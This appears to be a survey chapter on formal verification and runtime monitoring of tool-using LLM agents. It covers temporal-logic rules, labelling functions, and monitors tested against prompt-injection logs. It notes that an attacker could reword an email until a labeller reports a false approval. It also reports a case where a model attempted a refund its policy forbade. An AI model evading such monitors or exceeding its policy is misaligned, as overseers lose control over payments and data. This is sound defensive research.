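Size is a more immediate difficulty. Dolcetti and colleagues put recent language models at up to hundreds of billions of parameters, which makes them over a million times as large as the transformers in the competition. Verification runs out of memory early. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a network with one hidden layer and 4 gigabytes of weights, which took about 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor. Splitting the matrices between two processors halved this. With more layers, however, their method had to fall back on intervals in places, and the bounds for a six-layer network changed by more than 700. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39%.

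Agents add another problem because generating a tool call takes many forward passes. After each pass, the software uses the scores to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. If two tokens are plausible at each of 50 steps, there are 2⁵⁰ possible texts, or about 10¹⁵. A tiny change in a score can change which token is picked, and every later pass then runs on a different text. A bound on the scores of one pass therefore doesn't carry over to the next pass the way a bound on one layer carries over to the next layer.

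The tool's result, which may be a stranger's email, then enters the prompt. The weights describe only part of the system, and a proof about the whole run requires a model of both the full system and the environment that supplies such results.

### The verification trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, draws a much broader conclusion from these hardness results. The paper treats an AI system as a function with parameters θ, and gives it an alignment score between 0 and 1 that depends on its behaviour over all inputs. A system counts as aligned if its score is at least 1 − δ, for a chosen tolerance δ. A verifier must answer "aligned" or "unaligned", and the paper defines three qualities it could have:

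- It is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system.
- It is complete if it never rejects an aligned one.
- It is tractable if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of θ.

The trilemma is that no verifier has all three properties for every system in a sufficiently expressive class. One of the two theorems behind it shows that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. This follows from NP-completeness for ReLU networks, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, and from Rice's theorem for architectures that can simulate any computer. Agarwal notes that Rice's theorem does not cover deployed language models, so the relevant result for them is NP-hardness.

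The other theorem is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete, since it can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 when x > θ. It counts as aligned if θ ≤ 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 respond differently only to inputs between those two values. A verifier that tries no input in that range cannot tell them apart, so to stay sound it must reject both, even though the first is aligned.

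That argument works only if the verifier learns about the system by querying it. A verifier that reads the weights could simply compare θ with 0.05. The objection at the start of this section concerns such a verifier, so the second theorem matters little here. The trilemma holds without it, because the hardness theorem already rules out a verifier with all three qualities.

The theorems are weaker than the title suggests, because the trilemma, like Rice's theorem, leaves open whether a particular system can be certified. Agarwal also points out that any two of the three qualities are compatible, and gives bound propagation as an example of a sound and tractable method. The trilemma does not limit an engineer who can accept "unknown" as an answer.

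### Proofs from interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is research into which parts of a network do what. If we know how a network computes its answer, a proof can follow that mechanism and may avoid checking a huge number of cases. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried this approach on small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. They proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy and found that shorter proofs tended to go with a better understanding of the mechanism.

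Later work studies individual mechanisms in language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extracts the part of a transformer that handles one task and turns explanations of it into claims that a solver can check, such as that a given connection is necessary. These claims cover a finite set of inputs and a chosen list of candidate tokens.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies attention heads, the components that determine how strongly each position in a text draws on the others. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, as detectors of repeated words. Using 60 sentences with a repeated name, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head would keep attending most to the same position if every number in the tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that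 represent them) could shift by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other. The heads' behavior on the unaltered sentences does not reveal this difference.

Results are weaker for deeper layers, where the method estimates the error from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor, so these certificates are not strict proofs. On a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. A direct search for counterexamples suggested that up to 90.9% might be certifiable.

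The regions are also very small. According to Zhang and colleagues, shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. A region of that size contains no other sentence, only slightly distorted versions of the original. But for the office assistant, we would need to cover every email a supplier might send.

### Stating the rule

Faster solvers would meet only one of the general challenges of verified AI. The others are modelling the environment, modelling the learned component, writing the specification and designing systems that are correct by construction. Specifying how a language model should behave is especially hard. Dolcetti and colleagues observe that properties of generative models are harder to identify and formalise than those of classifiers.

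For ACAS Xu, distance and speed are inputs to the network, so an engineer can write a rule as ranges of numbers. The assistant's inputs are tokens, and some rules about them are still easy to formalise, such as "the reply never contains this account number", which is a condition on strings. But there is no known formula over tokens or activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) for "a person has approved this invoice". The same words can be an approval, a quotation of an earlier approval or a forgery, and the text may not show whether its sender had authority to approve anything. One could train a classifier to recognise approval from the activations, but a proof that used it would show only that the assistant acts in line with the classifier.

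"This is a leak" is just as hard to define, since the assistant can reveal an interview by which times it chooses. The formula for Rule 2 compares two runs, so it doesn't need that definition, and version 2.0 of the competition's specification language can express properties that use the same network more than once. But a solver would still need the set of all prompts that differ only in why a slot is busy. People can give that reason in any words and anywhere in their mail, and nobody has a formula for that set either.

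The competition's safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, comes closest to a rule about meaning. One of its two tasks is recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers generated variants of each question, used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and treated these lists as points and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The two best tools settled all 1,080 boxes across both tasks and found counterexamples in 662 of them.

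Even with a proof for every box, the classifier could still miss some ways of asking the question, because a new paraphrase may fall outside the boxes. A counterexample found inside a box may also not correspond to any sentence. The verified classifier has about 4,000 parameters, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces its inputs.

Engineers face the same problem with self-driving cars, because nobody can define "pedestrian" as a formula over pixels. One response is to specify how the whole car must behave, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object, and to derive from that what the detector must achieve. Similarly, we can state the office assistant's Rule 1 in terms of the approval button and the payment call, as in the oracle proofs. This gives the rule an exact meaning, but only because the rule ignores an email that reads "looks fine to me".

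## Who decides whether a formula's basic terms are true of text?

The invoice program stored approval in a variable, but the office assistant often has to find it in an email. Before anyone can check a formula about approvals, a labelling function has to mark which emails give approval.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, define this function exactly. They describe a run as a sequence of pairs, each consisting of an input that the agent receives and the output that it produces. Let I and O be the sets of possible inputs and outputs, and let P now stand for the set of basic terms in the formula. The labelling function is then

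L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P

Here (I × O)⁺ contains every finite, non-empty sequence of pairs, and 2^P contains every subset of P, so L takes the run so far and returns the terms that are true at this point. With P = {approve, withdraw, pay}, L returns {pay} when the agent makes a payment and the empty set when it looks at the calendar.

The labelling function L receives the whole run because the latest message may not be enough to decide whether a term is true. "Yes, go ahead" approves invoice 114 only if the assistant has just asked about invoice 114. Alamdari and colleagues count classifiers, unit tests, human feedback and language models among the possible labelling functions, so L doesn't have to be a neural network.

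### Checking a formula event by event

The TRAC method (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance) uses a labelling function, usually a language model, to label each event, and a conventional program to do the temporal reasoning. The program uses progression, which rewrites the formula after every event into one that the rest of the run must satisfy. If the result is True, the run satisfies the rule whatever happens next. If it is False, the run has violated the rule. With any other result, the program has not yet reached a verdict.

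Rule 1 does not cover the requirement that if someone withdraws approval of invoice 114, the assistant must not pay it until someone approves it again.

φ = G(withdraw → ψ), where ψ = ¬pay W approve

Let σ be the set of labels for the current event. Progression replaces a basic term with True if it is in σ and with False if it is not, and it handles "not", "and", "or" and "implies" part by part. The temporal operators need two more rules:

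prg(G α, σ) = prg(α, σ) ∧ G α
prg(α W β, σ) = prg(β, σ) ∨ (prg(α, σ) ∧ (α W β))

Here are four events:

| Event | Labels | Remaining formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a newsletter | none | φ |
| 2. Read "please hold off on 114" | withdraw | ψ ∧ φ |
| 3. Read the calendar | none | ψ ∧ φ |
| 4. Pay invoice 114 | pay | False |

At event 1, nobody withdraws anything, so the implication is true and only φ remains. At event 2, the implication applies, and ψ becomes False ∨ (True ∧ ψ), which simplifies to ψ. Event 3 changes nothing. At event 4, ψ becomes False ∨ (False ∧ ψ), which is False, and TRAC reports a violation.

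Monitors more often use an automaton compiled from the formula. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because people can read the remaining formula and can add or remove a rule during a run without recompiling. TRAC also returns a witness, which lists the events that changed the formula, in this run events 2 and 4.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labelling function is perfect, meaning that it never assigns a false term and never leaves out a relevant true one. Under that condition, any violation or satisfaction TRAC reports will stand however the run continues. TRAC may still fail to report a verdict that is already certain. For example, no run satisfies G p ∧ F ¬p, but progression returns this formula unchanged for as long as p holds. Alamdari and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such formulas seldom occur in real specifications. The need for perfect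 labels is a much bigger restriction, since few labelling functions for ordinary text will meet it.

### Language models as labellers and as judges

An alternative is to show a language model the whole log, with the rules in English, and ask which actions broke a rule. Alamdari and colleagues compared this kind of judge with TRAC in three simulated settings: a delivery problem with one truck, 20 packages and 27 rules; a text-based cooking game with four rules; and a science game with five. One rule required package 3 to arrive before package 2, and another required the agent to examine any item in the step after taking it.

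Several language-model agents produced the logs. Six models, from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then served both as labellers inside TRAC and as judges. In one condition the judges also received examples of compliance and violation, and in another they received both the examples and the correct labels for every step.

TRAC had the highest F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed violations, in all three settings. Even small models used as labellers did better than the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably help, which suggests that they mainly had trouble with the order of events, not with recognising each event.

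The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the reference answers came from TRAC itself, running with hand-coded labels. If a formula differed in meaning from its English version, a judge that read the English correctly would have lost points.

The models' labels were correct 98 to 99% of the time in the science game. They did equally well in the cooking game, except for Qwen at 87%. In the delivery problem, all six scored between 77 and 79%, so larger models did no better. One possible reason is that the prompt covered a single action, while some terms, such as whether a loading area is free, depend on earlier actions.

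Another experiment isolated the temporal reasoning by using logs of random observations, such as a red oval beside a deer, which are trivial to label. The judges had to say whether one event occurred and another followed later. Smaller models began to make more mistakes when about ten steps separated the events, and at larger gaps they did little better than guessing. The most capable models did well on this formula at gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy also fell with distance on a formula that allowed 16 alternative sequences of events.

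Similarly, accuracy declined as the number of rules grew from 1 to 20 and as each step described more objects. Adding the LTL formula to the prompt did not reliably help.

These models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools, so the exact distances are weak evidence about newer ones. A current model that can run code could also do the progression in code, which would keep the same division of labour. If the labels are correct, progression makes no mistakes about order, however long the log is.

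Alamdari and colleagues also used TRAC to intervene. Their program sampled possible continuations of a run three steps ahead and acted when a violation looked likely. It either drew five new outputs and kept the one with the fewest predicted violations, added the remaining formula to the prompt in English, or handed the step to a model instructed only to follow the rules. For every combination of model and setting, at least one of these measures lowered the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance. None of them guarantees compliance, and the predictions depend on the same labels.

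### What one wrong label does

Suppose a labeller gets 1% of events wrong, and its errors are independent. The probability that it labels n events without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 82% for 20 events and 13% for 200. For 99% of 200-event runs to be free of mistakes, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000.

A wrong label does not always lead to a wrong verdict. In the four-event run above, the label "withdraw" on the calendar event would change nothing, because an approval had already been withdrawn. The label "approve" on the same event would turn ψ into True, and TRAC would then miss the violation at event 4. It would also miss it if the labeller overlooked the withdrawal at event 2. The formula determines which errors matter:

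| Formula | One false label | One missed label |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬delete | a false *delete* raises a false alarm | a missed *delete* hides that deletion |
| F reply | a false *reply* marks the rule as satisfied | harmless if another reply follows |
| ¬pay W approve | a false *approve* before the first payment switches the rule off | harmless if another approval precedes the payment, otherwise a false alarm |
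| G(take → X examine) | a false *take* raises a false alarm unless the next event is an examination | a missed *take* hides at most one violation |

Rule 1 has the third form, which is particularly sensitive to false approvals. Suppose nobody approves invoice 114, but the labeller wrongly reports an approval at 1% of events. If the assistant pays the invoice at event 200, there is about an 86% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁹⁹) that the labeller reported a false approval at one or more of the 199 earlier events, which would make the monitor miss the violation.

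The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic, because a supplier can keep rewording an email until the labeller reports an approval.

Once TRAC reaches True or False, it stays there, so one wrong label can decide the rest of the run. Alamdari and colleagues therefore define a variant that restores the original formula after every verdict, which lets it count violations. A single wrong label changes that count only slightly.

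The reset causes trouble for Rule 1. When a person approves the invoice, the formula becomes True and the monitor restores ¬pay W approve. The payment that follows has no approval since the reset, so the monitor reports a violation although the assistant did nothing wrong. The false alarm disappears if L keeps returning a lasting fact, "invoice 114 has approval", at every later event. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to decide whether a term stands for an event or a continuing state.

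### Terms that need judgement

Many terms don't need a learned labeller. A few lines of code can read the recipient and the amount from a tool call. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule against processing a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. Code can compare the amount with the limit exactly, although the rule as written would allow two payments of $6,000. The code must also identify which tools make payments, which is harder when tools change during the run.

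Recognising an authorisation takes judgement if it arrives by email, but not if it arrives as a click on a button. If only five of the 200 events are emails that might contain an approval, and code labels the rest, the chance that a run has no wrong labels rises from 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% to 0.99⁵ ≈ 95%. Reducing the number of events the language model has to label in this way probably helps more than any feasible improvement to the model.

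For a term like "misleading", the perfect labelling function in the soundness theorem is undefined until somebody writes down a criterion. Professional fact-checkers face a similar problem when they turn a public statement into a claim they can check. They have to decide which period, population and measure the statement refers to, and *SoK* found no work that formally specifies this step. Fact-checking organisations also don't share a scale for their verdicts. One uses six grades, another uses five and calls the last "uncheckable", and there is no agreed way to convert between them. Two careful people can therefore label the same message differently without either making a mistake.

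"Consented" is easier. We could define it to mean that the account holder saw the amount, answered yes and has not since withdrawn that answer. Code can check who answered and what the assistant had shown them, so the only remaining question is whether the reply means yes.

With a learned labeller, a neural network that nobody can verify still decides whether the assistant had approval. The soundness theorem does not help, because it assumes correct labels. But the labeller is easier to test than a network that judges whole runs, because it only has to classify whether one email approves one invoice. An office can have people label a few thousand old emails and measure how often the labeller reports a false approval or misses a real one. Testing a judge of whole runs would require many complete runs with known answers, and the events in a run can occur in a huge number of different orders.

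If a labeller makes no mistakes on n independent test emails, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 emails without a mistake, and showing that it is below 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000. These figures apply only to emails that resemble the test set, and an attacker's email may not.

Developers can also choose which errors they prefer. The label "approve" permits a payment, so the labeller should report it only in clear cases and otherwise have the assistant ask the user. The label "withdraw" forbids a payment, so doubtful cases should count as withdrawals. This means more questions for the user, which seems acceptable for invoices. The reply to the objection is weaker when the label depends on events long past, because labelling a message such as "go ahead with the one from last week" requires the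 network to search a long history and is no longer a small task.

### From ordinary language to a formula

Someone also has to write the formula, usually by translating rules stated in ordinary language. Alamdari and colleagues did this by hand for two of their three settings. Language models could do it instead, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes specification as the bottleneck of the whole field. This survey reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2% of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) have the right meaning. PDDL describes a planning problem by its objects, initial state, goal and possible actions. If a translation is wrong, a verifier may correctly prove a statement nobody intended.

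Both numbers come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 145,918 pairs of text and PDDL about stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting tiles. The lower number is for GPT-4o without examples, and the higher one is for Gemma 2 27B after further training on the task. A parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's answers and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the correct problem.

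Many errors were about form. The models declared types for objects in domains that have no types, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations. The survey's range covers only two models from 2024, tested on planning puzzles with no safety rules or temporal formulas, so it is weak evidence of how well current models would translate Rule 1.

Newer results vary widely. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested GPT-4.1-mini on Planetarium problems, allowing two repair attempts. It scored 26.7%, or 41.7% with one worked example in the prompt. On AutoPlanBench, another set of planning problems, it scored 84.2% without the example. As with GPT-4.1-mini, translations by the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 often passed the automatic checks but matched the reference less consistently. One of those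 checks was a second assessment by a language model. Rosa and colleagues examined 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, report much better results. Employees of a video game testing company wrote 90 goals in plain English, half of which could not be expressed in the available terms. For those, the right answer was to say so. Six models from 2025 answered 92 to 96% of the 90 correctly. The models were given the list of objects and terms and had to write only the goal, which is closer to writing a rule for an agent whose tools are known. The error that would worry a safety engineer is writing a formula for a goal that the terms cannot express, and each model did this in two to four of 45 attempts.

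*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a specialised system for translating text into temporal logic. Its formulas were grammatical 93.7% of the time but had the intended meaning only 27.8% of the time. Older general models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 7 to 15% on the same test. Translating a description of an entire system seems harder still. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* tested 30 models on TLA+, a language engineers use to describe concurrent systems, and the best semantic score was 8.6%.

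In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 translate both plans and their expected behaviour for a model checker. The resulting verdicts had an F1 score of 96.3%, but a verdict can be right even when a translation is wrong.

Part of the variation comes from the choice of basic terms. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) point out that comparing two formulas is meaningless if they use different terms. Similarly, a monitor can't use a formula about "authorisation" if its labelling function reports only "approve". Developers should therefore fix the list of terms first and give it to the model. Danso and colleagues also found that general models did substantially better when asked to complete Python code that builds the formula.

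Another way to reduce errors is to avoid free text. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) break the translation into questions with preset answers. On three benchmarks, their translator matched or beat the best language models that run on local hardware, using as little as a tenth of the time and energy.

It is more practical for a person to check translation than labelling, because translation happens once per rule rather than at every event. But *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that people without training in formal methods can't easily tell whether a formula matches the requirement. It considers two aids: a short explanation that links each part of the sentence to a part of the formula, and a timeline that shows what the formula requires.

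Short example runs can help too. When Danso and colleagues tested models on 56 security requirements, the most common error was to give a temporal operator the wrong scope. In the withdrawal rule, a model might leave out the G:

withdraw → (¬pay W approve)

This formula applies only if the withdrawal is the first event. In the four-event run above, the first event is a newsletter, so the formula is True at once and the payment at event 4 goes unreported. Someone who has never seen LTL can still say that this run should count as a violation, because the assistant reads "please hold off on 114" and then pays invoice 114. That answer is enough to reject the formula without the G.

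## Which rules about order can be enforced while an agent runs?

If the formula and labels are correct, a monitor can check an agent's run without access to the language model or its prompt. To decide whether a payment breaks Rule 1, the monitor needs only the payment and the approvals before it, all of which pass through the harness. A developer can therefore replace the model and keep the monitor, which runs at step 4 of the agent loop.

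Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches a single run, has no information about the run's future and can intervene only by halting it. A safety property is a policy under which every forbidden run has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. The monitor never sees an infinite run as a whole, so some finite beginning of each forbidden run must already justify halting. Halting there rules out every continuation, so the policy must forbid all of them.

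The monitor cannot enforce every safety property. "No stranger ever sends the assistant a malicious email" is a safety property, but halting the assistant doesn't stop the stranger. The monitor must also be able to prevent the event that would break the rule. It can do this for Rule 1 as long as every payment goes through the harness. The monitor cannot enforce Rule 2, because it takes two runs to show a violation.

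### An automaton for Rule 1

Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart defined what a monitor can conclude partway through a run. Their three-valued version of LTL gives one of these verdicts on a formula φ after a finite beginning α:

- true, if αβ satisfies φ for every infinite continuation β
- false, if αβ violates φ for every infinite continuation β
- inconclusive, in all other cases

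| Formula | Events so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬delete | read | inconclusive |
| G ¬delete | read, delete | false |
| F reply | read, reply | true |
| G(request → F reply) | any | inconclusive |

A three-valued monitor always reports a verdict once it is certain, whereas progression in TRAC can miss one. However, the monitor has to be compiled in advance into an automaton, whose size in the worst case grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

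Rule 1 needs only three states. For a single invoice, the formula ¬pay W approve gives this automaton, which starts in *waiting*:

| State | Next state after *approve* | Next state after *pay* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | approved | violated | inconclusive |
| approved | approved | approved | true |
| violated | violated | violated | false |

Other events leave the state unchanged. Before the harness executes a call, the monitor looks up the state that the call would lead to. If that state is *violated*, the harness refuses the call and the automaton stays in *waiting*. Refusing the call keeps the violation out of the trace just as well as halting the run would, but lets the run continue.

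We can limit each approval to one payment by changing one entry in the table, so that *pay* leads from *approved* back to *waiting*. The verdict in *approved* then becomes inconclusive, because the assistant could still make a second, unapproved payment.

The automaton has a worse problem when there is more than one invoice. Suppose a person approves invoice 114 and the assistant pays invoice 115. The labels are *approve* and *pay*, in that order, and the automaton accepts the run. We could use a separate automaton for each invoice, but nobody knows in advance which invoices suppliers will send. The formula therefore needs a variable, which first-order temporal logic provides:

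G ∀i (pay(i) → O approve(i))

The operator O, "once", means that something holds now or held earlier. This formula is equivalent to requiring ¬pay(i) W approve(i) for every i, but it's easier to monitor because the monitor checks each payment only against what came before it. The monitor keeps a table of approved invoice numbers and looks up each payment in it. Adding the amount as another variable would stop the assistant from paying 5,000 dollars on an approval for 500.

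Leaving out a variable can also make a rule too strict. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel policy that forbids flights on routes shorter than 500 kilometres. If the formula doesn't mention the route, a single short trip bars the agent from booking any flight.

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds time windows. With O[0,24] approve(i), with time in hours, an approval expires after a day. The monitor can then delete expired approvals from its table, which would otherwise keep growing.

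### When every request must get a reply

No monitor can reach a verdict on G(request → F reply), the liveness property that every request eventually gets a reply. However long the monitor has watched, a missing reply may still come, and another request may still arrive and go unanswered. Developers who want to enforce such a rule have to replace it with a safety property.

The most direct replacement is a deadline, such as ten steps, which an automaton can check by counting. This detects a late reply but doesn't prevent one, because halting the assistant doesn't send the reply. To meet the deadline, the harness has to act, for example by sending a standard reply at step nine. If the deadline is in hours, the monitor also needs its own clock, because a monitor that runs only when the agent calls a tool won't detect a deadline that passes while the agent is idle.

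*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule with a deadline in steps and one without. Its version of "a, then eventually b" requires b to occur before a occurs again. If a is a request to the assistant and b is its reply, a second request that arrives before the first is answered violates the rule, even if both are answered later. A final request that never gets a reply does not violate it.

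Anand and colleagues instead check duties when the agent tries to finish. The agent ends its run by making a call named "done", which their system, MENTOR, refuses while any duty remains open. A monitor can enforce "the assistant doesn't finish while a request lacks a reply" because it is a safety property. But the agent could still go on reading the calendar forever, so MENTOR accepts "done" once the agent has used up a preset number of calls, even if the request is still unanswered.

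MENTOR also blocks some calls that break no rule at the time but make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the assistant must pay every approved invoice before it finishes, and may make no payments after closing the month's accounts. If it closes the accounts with an approved invoice unpaid, it can no longer finish without a violation. MENTOR finds such calls before deployment by treating the run as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment determines their results.

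### A replay of recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how well rules about order detect attacks. They applied the unmodified version of MonPoly, an established monitor for MFOTL, to existing logs and ran no agents themselves. Most of the logs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can divert an agent from its user's task. Another source, STAC, contains 483 attacks, each a sequence of tool calls that are harmless individually.

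The study used five general rules with the same form as Rule 1. Each requires an approval before one type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. The study identified each action's type from keywords in the tool's name.

The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8%) and 1,354 of the 1,931 AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Two other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks, so a bug in MonPoly probably didn't cause the errors.

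The rules raise too many false alarms to block actions automatically. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, 1,000 runs would produce about 7 correct alarms and 290 false ones. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for selecting runs for a person to review.

Most of the false alarms come from gaps in the logs. An AgentDojo run has only one user message, which sets the task, so the user has no chance to approve anything. In STAC, the user gives permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 attacks. If a log contains no approvals, the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" flags every payment, just as a list of forbidden keywords would. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where many harmless runs include payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. The logs also lack timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues could test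 rules with time windows, such as requiring consent within the past 24 hours, only on logs they had written themselves.

Approvals are much more common in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail customers under written policies. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gives explicit permission before the agent changes any data. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so these logs can't show how many attacks a monitor would catch.

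Where the logs contained useful history, more specific rules worked better. One rule flags a bank transfer only if the recipient has never appeared as a party in earlier account data. An attacker's account number usually appears only in the text of an email, so the rule still flags transfers to it. On the banking tasks, this rule reduced false alarms from 44.0% under the general payment rule to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. These false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but the specific rule also removed 75 false alarms across 700 harmless runs by many models. Any history that an attacker can write to must be authenticated before a rule relies on it.

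Some harm can't be detected from the order of tool calls. R-Judge, a third set of logs, includes many cases of bad advice, misinformation and leaked private details. The general rules flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones, so they were barely useful on this set.

### What happens after a refusal

A replay can't show what an agent would have done if the monitor had refused its call. The agent might ask for approval, try the same call again or give up. Several systems try to steer it towards a permitted action.

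*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which intervenes while the model is still writing a tool call. A developer states rules in a small language with operators such as "before" and "for all". As the model produces tokens, Agent-C parses them into a proposed call and translates the rules into first-order logic. A constraint solver then checks whether the trace would still satisfy the rules if the call were added. If not, Agent-C goes back and samples again, with a penalty on the rejected output, until the model produces a permitted call or the retries run out.

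This fine-grained version requires the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Commercial providers don't supply them, so with closed models Agent-C waits for the complete call and requests another if the first breaks a rule. The rules are equally strict in both versions, but the second discards more text.

A rule in Agent-C can also refer to data outside the trace. One τ-bench policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though the policy was in its instructions. With Agent-C, the harness looked up the original payment method in the shop's records, and the agent refused and passed the case to a human. This check is only as reliable as the tool that reads the records.

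On τ-bench, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Perfect compliance is expected, because no call runs unless the solver accepts it. The agents also completed more tasks within the rules, which is more informative. Sonnet's rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2% and GPT-5's from 66.1% to 70.6%. On the retail tasks, the rate for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B rose from 25.5% to 53.3%.

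Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use one set of first-order temporal rules for scoring, enforcement and training. Each rule κ has a weight w, and a finished run receives the score

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

To enforce rules during a run, AgentLTL adds each proposed call to the trace so far and checks the rules that a partial trace can violate. It leaves rules with "eventually" until the run has ended, in line with the three-valued account.

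The tests used artificial arithmetic tools and procedures of 2 to 50 calls. Without enforcement, order was the main weakness of all seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls.

Elkoussy and Perez then compared two responses to a violation. In the first, the harness refused the call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it. This raised the average score of five models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered the scores of two others. In the second, the harness ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Three models scored lower with this response than with warnings or no enforcement, because they had no chance to recover. Since an agent can override the warnings, they don't guarantee that it follows the rule. This evidence therefore shows how agents react to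 refusals rather than how to enforce a rule strictly.

Stopping a run can itself do damage. If the assistant has withdrawn money from one account but not yet paid it into another, stopping then leaves the money in neither account. Elkoussy and Perez note that the right response may be to undo the earlier steps or call a person.

The score made up half of the reward used to train a 4-billion-parameter model. The other half depended on the answer and on how closely the run matched a reference. On the full benchmark, the model's average score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its rate of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. It also improved on types of procedure that were not in its training data. Training makes violations less frequent, so a monitor interrupts less often, but the trained model can still break any rule.

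When MENTOR refuses a call, it also advises the agent. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR tells it which rule forbids this and which call to make first. Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs were correct. On their retail tasks, the open-weight model Gemma 4 succeeded on 16% without any protection, 19% with AgentSpec, a system that enforces hand-written rules, and 40% with MENTOR's advice. The rules for AgentSpec came from MENTOR's own translation procedure, so better rules probably don't explain the whole difference. A language model translated the policies and labelled free text, so the method's success depends on how well it does both.

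### Checking a workflow before it runs

Some agents leave much less to the model because they can move only along the edges of a workflow graph drawn by the developer. The graph's nodes are model calls, tool calls and human decisions. Agentproof, the system by Xavier and colleagues, extracts such graphs from four common frameworks and checks them before deployment.

Suppose a workflow reads an invoice and then sends it either to a person for approval or, if it is urgent, straight to payment. Agentproof searches through pairs of a node in the graph and a state of the rule's automaton, starting with (*read invoice*, *waiting*). It reaches (*payment*, *approved*) through the approval node and (*payment*, *violated*) along the urgent route, which it reports to the developer as a counterexample. With n nodes and three states there are at most 3n pairs, so the search is fast. The basic checks of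 a graph's structure took about a tenth of a second for 5,000 nodes.

Unlike a monitor, this search covers every path, including those that no test has tried. In one of 18 sample workflows, it found a missing human review that did not show up in ten random runs. Xavier and colleagues wrote these workflows and included typical mistakes on purpose, so the number of defects they found can't be used to estimate how common defects are in practice.

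Agentproof's guarantee concerns the graph. The tool treats a visit to the approval node as an approval, so the developer must make sure that a refusal leads somewhere else. It also assumes that the agent can take every conditional branch, which may produce false alarms. In one framework, it recognises human decisions by the word "human" in a node's name. If a node is a model that can call any tool, the graph contains almost no information about the order of those calls.

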